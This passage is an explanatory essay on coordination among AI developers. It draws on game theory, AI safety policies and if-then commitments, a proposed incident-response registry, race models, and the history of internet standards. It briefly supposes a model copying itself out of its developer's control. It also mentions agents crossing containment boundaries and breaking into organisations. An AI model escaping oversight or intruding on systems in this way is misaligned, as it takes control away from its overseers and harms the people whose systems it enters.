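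Each delivered message adds one level of "A knows that B knows", but being certain that an attack will be joint requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may fail to arrive, they cannot create any common knowledge that would not have arisen without any messages. A shared clock still helps a little, because at five o'clock everyone with access to it knows the time and knows that the others know it.

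People reach common knowledge when they witness an announcement together. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them together that at least one child is muddy, which they already knew. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and realised that he was the muddy one, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes when their father asks again.

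If the father had told each child the same thing in private, neither could have worked it out, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew. Developers can therefore learn more from a public notice of an AI incident than from private e-mails with the same text, because each developer also learns that the others have seen it.

### Rubinstein's e-mail game

Real generals would accept being 99% sure, and so would most developers. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that even this can be hard to act on. In his game, only one of two players learns which coordination game they are playing. Their computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until a message is lost. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) retell the game with the two generals.

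Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy is ready for battle, and only A finds out whether it is. If the enemy is not ready, A sends a message to B, B confirms it, A confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. A successful joint attack gives each general a payoff of 1, any failed attack gives each attacker -10, and staying put gives 0.

If B hears nothing, there is a 92% chance that the enemy is ready, so B stays put. If A knows the enemy is not ready and has sent the first message but received no confirmation, either A's message or B's confirmation was lost. A's message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because B could send a confirmation only if A's message arrived. So A believes there is just over a 50% chance that B heard nothing and will stay put. Attacking would lose at least 4.5 on average, so A stays put too, even though A knows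 that a joint attack would succeed.

Next suppose B has received the first message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. The chance that the confirmation never reached A is again just over 50%. In that case A is staying put, so B does the same. The same argument applies to every later message, so the generals never attack, even after 50 confirmations.

They do much better if A sends one message and B does not confirm it. A attacks whenever the enemy is not ready, and B attacks on receiving the message. A is 99% sure that B has received it, so attacking is worth 0.89 on average. B knows that A will attack. They attack together in 99% of the cases where the enemy is not ready. This works as long as fewer than one message in 11 is lost.

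The number of confirmations matters less than how confident each side can be about the other's beliefs. Game theorists measure this with a looser version of common knowledge called common *p*-belief, where *p* is a level of confidence. A fact is common 90%-belief, for example, if each general is at least 90% sure of it, at least 90% sure that the other is that sure too, and so on without end. After the single message arrives, it is common 99%-belief that the enemy is not ready, but with endless confirmations this is never even common 50%-belief. The confirmations do harm because each general waits for the next one before acting.

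It would also help to change the generals' incentives. They could bind themselves to a plan before sending any messages, so that neither can back out later. Or they could share the loss, so that a general who stays put while the other attacks also loses 10. Morris and Shin show that sharing the loss makes a joint attack likely under any system of messages, provided attacking is the right choice nearly all the time. An emergency halt to AI training would presumably be the right choice only rarely, so developers could not rely on this result.

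Adding people to the conversation doesn't necessarily make coordination possible. Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that coordination could still fail with more realistic timing, and with several players who meet in public but never all at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate if messages rarely fail. A shared bulletin for incident warnings could serve as the mediator without having any power over its readers.

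### What working protocols do instead

Designers of real protocols accept a small risk of failure and decide in advance how to handle it. A computer that sends data keeps a copy until it receives an acknowledgement, and sends the data again if none comes. Once the acknowledgement arrives, the two computers do not go on to confirm that it was received.

Deadlines can resolve uncertainty about timing. Morris and Shin describe generals whose messages always arrive, either instantly or after a short delay, but whose clocks do not agree. Each general wants to be sure not to attack first, so each tries to wait slightly longer than the other, and neither ever attacks. If both have accurate clocks and know the longest possible delay, one general can avoid this by setting an attack time later than the latest possible delivery.

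The parties also need to agree on what each will do by default if the other doesn't reply. Suppose two developers agree that either can call a 24-hour halt to tests of AI agents with internet access. At noon, developer A calls a halt to begin at six. If B hasn't acknowledged it by two, A tries another channel, like the hotlines governments keep for emergencies. If B still hasn't replied by six, A halts anyway. At worst, A loses a day of testing while B continues.

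Under that agreement, B keeps testing if it receives nothing, so a lost message means a missed warning. The developers could instead agree to halt unless an all-clear arrives every morning. A lost message would then cause a needless halt, and anyone who could block the all-clear could stop both companies' tests. Which default is better depends on how often messages fail and how much worse it is to miss a warning than to halt unnecessarily.

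Having only a few possible responses also helps. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends want to meet somewhere along a street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end if it is dry and the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather and the other has a slightly unreliable forecast. Each moves a little towards where the other might mistakenly be, then moves again to allow for the other's adjustment. The only stable outcome is for both to ignore the weather and always go to the same spot. If they could choose only between the bar and the restaurant, a good forecast would be enough for them to follow the weather. An alert may therefore work better if developers choose between "carry on" and "halt" than if each is meant to slow down in proportion to the danger.

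### Promises with a trigger

A halt agreement is a small if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing development unnecessarily. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that prevent this. A developer that thinks the danger is far off can readily agree, because it gives up nothing until a model has that ability.

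Several frontier developers have made such promises in their safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the main policies as they stood in 2025. Anthropic had AI Safety Levels, OpenAI had "High" and "Critical" risk levels, and Google DeepMind had Critical Capability Levels. When a model reached one of these levels, its developer had to strengthen its safeguards. The policies named who would decide and included firm promises to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards were missing.

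In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its public promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suggests that Anthropic found the damage to its reputation bearable. Rivals will probably draw the same conclusion about other developers' promises, since a company that writes its own policy can rewrite it before it has to keep the promise.

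Mengesha notes that even Anthropic's old promise allowed for lowering the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Such an exception can make a promise more believable because the developer won't have to hold back alone, but much depends on the condition. If two developers each promise to pause only when well ahead, neither will pause in a close race, when both are under the most pressure to cut corners. If each instead promises to pause whenever the other does, the promises still apply in a close race, but each developer must be able to see whether the other has really paused.

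Mengesha objects that the policies mostly concern what happens inside each company. They also sort dangers into separate categories, such as cyber and biological risks, and have no clear trigger for an event that falls into more than one. In one example, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the situation is. The developer, its cloud provider and the government might have to hold their first discussion of what to do while it is happening.

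### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A trigger is only useful if it comes before the catastrophe, and developers can't be sure that it will while they disagree about where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in laboratory experiments published in 2012 and 2014. Each member of a group decided how much of their own money to contribute to a common effort. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss.

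In the 2012 experiment, groups generally contributed enough when they knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. Contributions collapsed when they did not know where it was. The 2014 experiment varied the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups often avoided the loss when that range was narrower than a certain width, and almost never did when it was wider.

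A simple example with ten developers shows why. Suppose each can contribute up to 20 units of caution. Each unit lowers a developer's own payoff by 1, and a catastrophe would lower every developer's payoff by 30. If everyone knows that preventing it takes 150 units, each can contribute 15. A developer that contributed one unit less would gain 1 and lose 30, so nobody has reason to cut back.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200.

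| Possible location of the threshold | What one more unit saves its contributor, on average | Cost of the unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 30, if it is the last unit needed | 1 | Each can safely contribute 15 |
| 140 to 160 | 1.5 | 1 | Each can safely contribute 16 |
| 100 to 200 | 0.3 | 1 | Nobody contributes |

With the widest range, one more unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to the developer that contributes it. Everyone therefore contributes nothing and loses 30, although contributing 20 each would have made them all safe. The last unit is worth more to its contributor than it costs only if the range is narrower than 30 units.

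Mengesha cites the 2014 experiment in support of sharing plans, and says that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 results support this only for the location. Mengesha also attributes the collapse to each party's doubts about how the others will respond. But in the ten-developer example, a developer that faces the widest range gains by contributing nothing even if it knows exactly what the other nine will do. Sharing plans would not change that, but research that narrowed down where the danger begins could, and so could a rule that penalized a developer for contributing too little.

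### A registry of plans

Sharing plans could still help developers that are willing to act but don't know what others will do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose. An independent technical panel with rotating members would compile a library of possible emergencies and the harm each might cause. Frontier developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a response plan. Each plan would give the threshold for acting, the actions, and the money, staff or other resources set aside for them.

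All the plans would be dated and follow the same format, so that the registry could compare them, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. In the case of the model that has copied itself out of its developer's control, the developer's plan might rely on a cloud provider to shut down the machines running the copy within an hour, while the provider's plan is to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, and only a comparison shows that they conflict. The library could be open to a wide audience, but only the relevant parties and the authority that runs the registry might see the plans. Exercises and real incidents would show where the scenarios needed changing.

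Mengesha wants to reward good plans with benefits such as lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, or take out a form of insurance, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. In Fearon's terms, the bond would tie their hands. It would make the filings more credible, provided it was large enough and someone could tell when the trigger had occurred.

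A public authority would keep the registry. Within one country, a government can easily run it, offer the rewards and collect the bonds. Between countries, no one could collect a bond from a state that refused to pay. Mengesha does not expect a single global registry and suggests starting with national registries, groups of laboratories or agreements between pairs of countries, all with compatible procedures so that they can link up later. At first, an international version would be more like a voluntary exchange of plans.

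The smallest useful registry would need scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing panel and regular exercises. Mengesha argues for setting up an imperfect system soon rather than waiting for a perfect one, but admits that a registry could fail in several ways. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and others might feel safe because the plans exist. The panel might leave out important dangers, perhaps under pressure from the companies it covers. Exercises would expose some of the empty plans, but a company that can carry out its plan may still decide not to in a real emergency.

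### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

The case for a registry assumes that rivals are safer when they know more about each other. A model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013 gives reason to doubt this. In the model, developers race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. A developer's speed is its ability minus its caution, and the fastest developer wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution. Developers may also be hostile to one another, and a fully hostile developer sees a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

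Suppose two fully hostile developers each have an ability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both know that A's ability is 0.7 and B's is 0.4, B gives up all caution, since it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A can choose a caution of just under 0.3 and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If neither developer knows even its own ability, the best choice for each is a caution of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

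The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two developers. With half hostility, a rival's safe success is worth half as much as one's own. In the last column, ability ranges from 0 to 2, so differences in ability matter more relative to caution.

| What each developer knows | Full hostility | Half hostility | Full hostility, wider range of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
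| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both abilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as developers learn more about their own and each other's abilities. In all three columns, developers are safest when they know nothing. But a real developer always has some idea of its own ability, so the useful comparison is between knowing only its own ability and knowing its rival's as well. Learning the rival's ability does not change the average danger in the first column, reduces it in the second and increases it in the third.

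These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that caution always slows a developer down, and that each developer chooses its caution only once and cannot make a binding agreement. If developers can observe each other and respond, disclosure also lets them make matching promises to pause, which the model leaves out. If the leader wrongly believes that a rival is close behind, learning the truth may let it slow down.

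The model also covers only disclosures of ability. A developer that publishes a cheap way to contain its agents makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage for everyone, and a report of a failed safeguard lets others fix the same fault. An incident format could therefore include which boundary the agent crossed and how containment failed, but omit test scores for unreleased models. It could not hide a developer's abilities completely, because rivals who read that an agent broke into a well-defended company also learn that the developer has a model capable of doing so.

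## How did the internet get common standards without a government in charge?

The internet's main protocols are the best-known case of standards that spread worldwide although nobody could compel everyone to use them. Like the incident-report format in the ten-developer example, they have network effects. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols, and Mallik Tatipamula call for an "IETF for AI" in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM. They argue that neutral governance, with no company or government in control, created the trust that led the world to adopt the internet. But the US government did a great deal to get the protocols started.

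### From ARPANET to TCP/IP

In 1969 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began linking research computers in a network called ARPANET. An informal group of graduate students wrote its first common protocol, NCP, assuming there would only ever be one network. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with the new ones for AI agents, explains why that assumption failed. In the early 1970s ARPA was also building radio and satellite networks, which had different packet sizes, delays and ways of failing, and NCP could not connect them. Two new protocols solved the problem. IP gives each packet of data an address and routes it from one network to the next, and TCP makes sure the whole message arrives in order.

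An international committee might have set the standard instead. In 1975 a group of network researchers from several countries, chaired by Cerf, agreed on a protocol and submitted it to the CCITT, the international body for telephone and telegraph standards. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that the telecom engineers who dominated the CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned and went to ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn directed a small community of contractors working on TCP/IP. They had far more control there than they would have had on any international committee.

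On 1 January 1983 ARPA disabled NCP on ARPANET, so contractors who wanted to stay connected had to use TCP/IP. ARPA could order its contractors to switch, so it did not have to wait for enough of them to do so voluntarily. It had also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix, so other universities could get working software for almost nothing.

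### Why the official standard lost

Most governments and formal standards bodies backed a rival set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). ISO began work on it in 1977 after a British proposal. OSI's supporters wanted computers from different manufacturers to work together, partly to make customers less dependent on IBM and the telephone monopolies. By the mid-1980s, OSI had the support of the European Economic Community, many national governments and large computer companies, including IBM itself. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the US Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used OSI after August 1990.

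The OSI committees were open to any interested party, and every standard had to pass through four formal stages. Hundreds of engineers attended, many with a product or a pet project to protect. An American delegate later recalled that IBM's representatives played the others "like a violin". When the computer engineers and the telecom engineers could not agree on how to carry data, the committees put both designs into the standard. In August 2021, APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, published a retrospective that describes the two designs as mutually incompatible. It also says that the software built from the OSI documents was fragmentary and that the different versions probably did not work with one another.

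Companies also had to buy the OSI specifications from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could read and use the TCP/IP specifications for free. An engineer at IBM France remembered that TCP/IP was free and only had to be loaded, while OSI was more complete but expensive. Public agencies that had officially committed to OSI began to buy TCP/IP, and APNIC reports that vendors helped them write excuses for doing so. By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees designing OSI did their work by e-mail over TCP/IP.

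Chiappa (2013), an engineer who lived through the contest, found IEEE Spectrum's account accurate but thought it dwelt too much on committees. He thought TCP/IP's head start in users mattered a great deal, because a bigger network lets each user reach more people. According to *Information Systems Dynamics* (2021), that lead grew in 1991, when Britain's JANET and several other European research networks adopted TCP/IP and connected to the American network. Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web to the public the same year, and after 1993 the Web's growth made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace.

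It is hard to say which advantage was decisive, since working software, free specifications, subsidies and a growing user base all favoured the same side. Of the two American orders, the 1983 one succeeded when the software existed and ARPA controlled the network. The 1988 order covered a whole government's purchases but failed because agencies could buy few working products. Some Europeans disliked depending on a technology under American control and called it "DoD IP", after the Department of Defense, but they ended up using it, much as the weaker player in the game of rival preferences accepts the other's format.

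### How the IETF makes a standard

A dispute in 1992 did much to shape the way the IETF works. The internet was outgrowing its system of addresses, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), its senior technical body, proposed borrowing a protocol from OSI. Engineers at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, protested and threw out their leaders. IEEE Spectrum presents this as prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, disagrees. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen, and that people were angry because the board had picked it before they had finished comparing the candidates. The IETF reorganised itself afterwards. A standard now usually goes through these steps:

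1. One or more people write an Internet-Draft and post it for discussion. Anyone may do this.
2. A working group decides whether to adopt the draft. Khare, Karan and colleagues (2022), in *The Web We Weave*, examined 32,872 drafts from 2000 to 2019 and put the share that a group adopts at about 20%.
3. The group argues over the draft on a public mailing list and revises it until the chair finds rough consensus.
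4. Engineers write software that follows the draft and check that different versions work together. Some do this early, and others wait until after publication.
5. The chair makes a last call for objections, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then reviews the draft and decides whether to approve it.
6. The IETF publishes the text as a Request for Comments (RFC), which is free to read. About three quarters of the drafts that working groups adopt get this far, or roughly 15% of all drafts.
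7. Companies and network operators decide for themselves whether to use it.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), published by the IETF as RFC 7282, explains the third step. It says that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. A chair should ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. If an objection is valid, the group changes the proposal. If the group has seriously considered the objection and has good reasons to go ahead anyway, the chair may declare rough consensus over the objector's protest, though the objector can appeal.

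The number of supporters is therefore a poor guide to consensus. Suppose a hundred people support a protocol and a handful warn that it will cause congestion. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. Now suppose all but one of half a dozen experts favor a well-tested algorithm, and the other prefers a more elegant design. The majority explain why an untested design is not worth the risk. The objector then gets a hundred people to write in, mostly colleagues from the same company, but they have no reasons to give when the chair asks. Resnick says the chair may still find rough consensus for the tested algorithm.

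The IETF has no members, so it had no way to determine who was entitled to vote. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to get a rough idea of where to start the discussion. Resnick complains that some chairs had begun to treat the loudest hum as the winner.

This method makes it hard for a company to get its way by filling the room with supporters, which would be just as useful among rival AI developers. It also relies heavily on the chair's technical judgement. Engineers can test whether a protocol causes congestion, but they can't settle by experiment whether a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe is acceptable. If a working group overruled a developer on such a question, it could not make the developer comply.

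The IETF's requirement for working software set it apart from OSI, but the IETF has since loosened it. A specification once needed at least two independent implementations that worked together before it could rise to the second of three levels. In 2011 the IETF abolished the middle level and stopped asking for a formal report, reasoning that wide use was proof enough. Some working groups still ask for evidence of working software. By August 2021, according to APNIC's count, 79% of the 4,832 documents on the standards track were at the lowest level, Proposed Standard, and only 122 had reached the highest. Most users apparently see no practical difference between the levels. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, that protocols had become more complex and took longer to produce.

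### A committee drawn by lot

The IETF chooses its leaders through a committee of ordinary participants. Each year, ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who qualify, for example by having attended three of the last five meetings. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2023) describes a way to make the draw so that outsiders can check it.

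About half the seats on the IESG and the IAB come up for selection each year, usually for two-year terms. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) requires the committee to choose either the current holder or someone better for each seat. The IAB must then confirm the candidates for the IESG, and the trustees of the Internet Society, a separate non-profit, must confirm those for the IAB.

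Participants can also remove a leader mid-term. If 20 people who qualify for the nominating committee sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee by the same random draw, and a three-quarters majority of that committee can dismiss the leader. Because the draw is random, nobody can know in advance whom to lobby.

### The parts that have a centre

The internet's many independent networks share one system of names. To reach a site such as example.org, a computer has to find the matching numerical address. The search starts from the root, a short list that shows who keeps the records for .org, .com, .fr and every other ending. If there were two competing roots, the same name could lead to two different places. So somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and a protocol can't do that by itself.

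For many years Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept the internet's registers of names and numbers with US government funding. His role became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). In 1998 the work passed to ICANN, a new non-profit corporation in California, under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which kept its supervisory role until 2016. The world had already adopted TCP/IP by 1998, so ICANN's neutrality can't explain that adoption, but it may help explain why countries still share one root for domain names.

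Charles Mok, a long-time participant in internet governance, attributes ICANN's success to unusually good luck. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he points out that the American government wanted to hand over the resources ICANN manages, and capable people were ready to take them on. Domain name fees also give ICANN a steady income. Mok doubts that AI can repeat this, because people wanted a single internet, but hardly anyone wants a single AI and countries would rather have their own systems. Countries could keep those systems and still share warnings, however. They would need only a common vocabulary and perhaps the neutral registry of model and agent identifiers that Tatipamula and Cerf propose, so that everyone who reads a warning knows which agent it refers to.

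The IETF is also less decentralised than its open participation suggests. Khare and colleagues, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. They measured influence by how far people connected others in the IETF's e-mail discussions, rather than by how many drafts they wrote. The same tenth sent about 44% of the e-mails, and many of them worked for a few organisations. Companies can pay engineers to take part full-time, while critics say that the IETF's confrontational manners keep non-profit groups out.

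Influence has become somewhat less concentrated. In 2000–2004, losing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the largest connected group of correspondents by more than half. By 2015–2019, it would have taken losing about 15% to do the same. But newcomers now take longer to reach the top tenth. Influential participants have far more chances to shape a standard than someone who only reads the mailing list, though none of these figures shows that they get their way against good objections.

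### How far the comparison with AI stretches

Bucknall and colleagues take the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as their main example of an AI agent protocol. Anthropic released it in November 2024 to give agents one format for using outside tools. Like TCP/IP, it has network effects, and a small group approves the official text although nobody has to follow it. (A few companies hold most of that power in the case of MCP.)

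Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison. Public money paid for decades of research on internet protocols, whereas companies have developed agent protocols in months and may treat them as commercial assets. Agent protocols have also spread much faster. About 15 months after its launch, MCP had over 70,000 potential servers (programs that offer tools to agents), while the internet took around two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. This leaves much less time to notice a mistake before thousands of systems depend on it. An AI agent's behaviour can also change whenever its developer updates the model, while the human weaknesses that swindlers exploit online stay much the same.

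The study also leaves out geopolitics on purpose. That is reasonable for software standards, but the main parties to a catastrophic-risk agreement would include rival states. Its comparison concerns protocols that help systems connect, so it gives some reason to expect that developers could agree on a format for incident reports, but very little reason to expect that they would accept a shared limit on training.

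### Four conditions behind the internet's success

Internet standards probably spread without an enforcer because adopters benefited immediately, engineers could fix errors, failed tests were visible, and adopters weren't harmed when their rivals adopted the standards too. Some measures against an AI catastrophe meet these conditions far better than others.

| Measure | Does an adopter gain at once? | Can people repair errors? | Is failure visible? | Is a rival's adoption harmless? |
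|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Yes, once there is a network to join | Yes | Yes | For users, yes; for sellers of closed systems, no |
| Incident-report format | Once enough others report | Yes | For garbled reports, but not missing ones | Mostly |
| Common test for dangerous abilities | Once buyers or governments accept it | Only before the ability does harm | Not when a dangerous model passes | Mostly |
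| Stronger protection of model weights | Partly | Not after a theft | Often not | Mostly |
| Limit on training | No | Not if the limit is too loose | Not if the run is secret | Yes |

A university that installed TCP/IP could use an existing network straight away. The first users had no network to join, which is why ARPA's orders and subsidies mattered. A government could get a common format for incident reports started in the same way, by requiring it from the AI developers it buys from. A developer that accepts a limit on training gets no comparable immediate benefit, and if the limit prevents a catastrophe, nobody will be able to show that it did. The internet's security upgrades also offered early adopters little, and they spread slowly.

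Engineers could publish an internet standard before they knew how well it would work, because they could correct it later. The designers of TCP/IP did not foresee how many addresses the world would need. Their successors were looking for a remedy by 1992 and defined a new version of IP in 1996, and the network kept running in the meantime. APNIC says that only experience can show whether a specification will still work at a much larger scale. Developers could improve an incident-reporting format in this way after each minor accident. The method does not work for a limit on training, because developers might discover that the limit was too loose only when a catastrophe happened.

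Running code was such a good test because failures were visible. If two programmers read a specification differently, their programs can't exchange data, and both find out as soon as they try. A test for dangerous abilities gives no such signal. A model may pass because it lacks the ability, or because the testers failed to bring it out. Security failures can also go unnoticed, as they did at two of the three organisations that Claude broke into. People who keep a secret biological arsenal or hide a training run deliberately prevent others from noticing.

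Rivals could share TCP/IP because one user's connection took nothing away from another's. Companies that sold closed systems stood to lose, however, because open standards let their customers buy elsewhere. These companies could slow work on the competing OSI standards through their seats on its committees, but they had much less influence over the ARPA contractors who developed TCP/IP. AI currently has no similarly independent group to write its standards, because the companies with the most to lose from a strict standard also have most of the expertise needed to write one.

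A rival's restraint does not harm a developer, but it tempts the developer to free-ride. If a rival state protects its laboratories well, criminals are less likely to steal a dangerous model, but outsiders find it harder to see whether the rival is training one that it promised not to build.

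## Why did the internet's safer protocols spread so slowly?

The internet's early protocols had very little security because the first users were mostly academics who trusted one another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-replicating program that disabled over 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those then connected. Engineers could no longer rely on that trust, and they began to write safer protocols. Bucknall and colleagues look at four of these protocols and find that each worked long before most of the internet used it.

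### Four fixes and how far they got

HTTP, the protocol of the Web, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the connection, and the website presents a certificate to prove which site it is. A computer looking up a name in the Domain Name System, the internet's shared system of names, can't tell a forged answer from a real one, so DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign its records. Networks also rely on each other's claims about who holds which addresses. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record that names the network allowed to announce it. IPv6, the new version of IP, provides more addresses than the old version, IPv4, which has room for only about 4.3 billion, and is less of a security measure than the other protocols.

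| Fix | Danger | Specified | Adoption in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Eavesdropping and altered pages | 2000 | Over 90% of pages loaded in Chrome | Certificates were expensive and hard to install |
| IPv6 | Too few addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users | It doesn't work with IPv4 |
| DNSSEC | Forged answers to name look-ups | 2005 | Under 10% of names | Signing helps only if others check |
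| RPKI | Hijacked routes | 2012 | About half of routes have a signed record | Signing helps only if others check |

These percentages measure different things. The IPv6 figure, which Bucknall and colleagues took from Google's running count in October 2026, is the share of Google's visitors who connect over IPv6. Their DNSSEC figure comes from a public statistics site that counts signed names. For HTTPS, they report only that half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default in 2017, but Google's figures for HTTPS use in Chrome have been above 90% for several years.

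That RPKI figure fits with other measurements. The share of IPv4 routes with a signed record passed 50% in 2024, according to a public monitor run by NIST. *Sibling Prefixes* (2025) studied pairs of IPv4 and IPv6 address blocks that serve the same sites. The share of pairs with no signed record for either block fell from 40% in September 2020 to almost 20% four years later. The implied coverage of nearly 80% isn't directly comparable with NIST's 50%, because a pair counts as covered even if only one of its blocks has a record.

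### Who pays and who benefits

In all four cases, the adopter bears the burden of switching immediately, much of the benefit goes to other people, and the old version still works. The cases differ in how many others have to act before the adopter benefits.

HTTPS depends on the fewest parties, because a website and a visitor's browser can encrypt their connection whatever everyone else does. But website owners used to have to buy a certificate and install it, which was difficult, while the harm from an unencrypted page fell on visitors, who rarely noticed it. For two decades, websites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry's rules required it.

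About half of all users could not reach a website that used only IPv6, so a site that adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 as well. As long as early adopters run both, latecomers can stay on IPv4 and still reach everybody. Networks also learned to share one IPv4 address among many devices, which eased the address shortage that was supposed to force the switch to IPv6.

Signing a domain's records with DNSSEC protects only visitors whose internet provider checks the signatures, and a signing mistake can make the site unreachable for those same visitors. HTTPS may also have weakened the case for DNSSEC, since a forged DNS answer usually leads to a site that can't present the right certificate.

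Bucknall and colleagues add a psychological obstacle. People used to a free, insecure default may refuse to pay for a secure version they would have bought if it had been the only option.

### How one network's signature fails to protect it

Networks find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. BGP itself cannot check whether the network at the end of a route holds those addresses. In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered a block on YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom complied by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. A carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan.

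Even if a bank signs an RPKI record for its addresses, a hijacker can still announce a route to a smaller block of them. Networks prefer routes to smaller blocks, so they choose the hijacker's route unless they check it against the signed record.

1. Nobody checks. The bank's customers all reach the hijacker, just as they would have if the bank had signed nothing.
2. Network A, which connects directly to the bank, starts to check. It discards the false route, and its customers reach the bank. Everyone else still reaches the hijacker.
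3. Network B starts to check too, but it reaches the bank through a carrier that doesn't. B discards the false route and hands its traffic to the carrier, which sends it to the hijacker. B has paid for checking, and its customers are no safer.
4. The carrier starts to check. B's customers are now safe. So are the customers of network C, which gets all its routes from the carrier and has never checked anything.

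The bank can't buy this protection for itself, and C has no reason to start checking. If half of all address blocks have signed records and a fifth of networks check them, with no connection between the two, a network picked at random has a one in ten chance of stopping a given hijack with its own check. Signing all the remaining blocks would only raise that to one in five.

Checking is also harder to observe than signing. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) notes that researchers have no standard way to measure checking. One project, RoVista, scores each network by how many invalid routes it filters out. The 50% coverage in the table refers only to signing, so it is a poor guide to how much traffic is safe. Networks that check have to keep up with a lot of short-lived data. *pqRPKI* (2026) counted 319,186 signed authorisations on one day in August 2025,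 and cites a measurement in which signed objects stayed valid for between eight hours and three days, depending on the regional registry. Checking also does not catch a careful hijacker who fakes a route that ends at the bank's real network.

### What finally moved HTTPS

Bucknall and colleagues attribute the spread of HTTPS to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government order. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began offering free certificates to the public in late 2015, with software that installs and renews them automatically. Let's Encrypt had limited power, because a certificate is only useful if browsers accept it.

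Browser makers had far more leverage over website owners. From 2017 Google's Chrome labelled a growing number of HTTP pages "not secure", and by July 2018 it labelled all of them. Nearly everyone uses a browser from one of a few companies, so an owner who stayed with HTTP could not avoid the warning and risked losing visitors.

The US government had authority only over its own websites, and it ordered all of them to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. HTTPS already worked, unlike the OSI protocols the government had ordered its agencies to buy in 1988. The order, Google's browser warnings and cheaper certificates came so close together that it is hard to say how much each one did. The warnings probably reached the most sites, though Google could hardly have justified them while certificates were still expensive. Nobody has used comparable pressure for DNSSEC, and browsers don't warn people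 about unsigned domain names.

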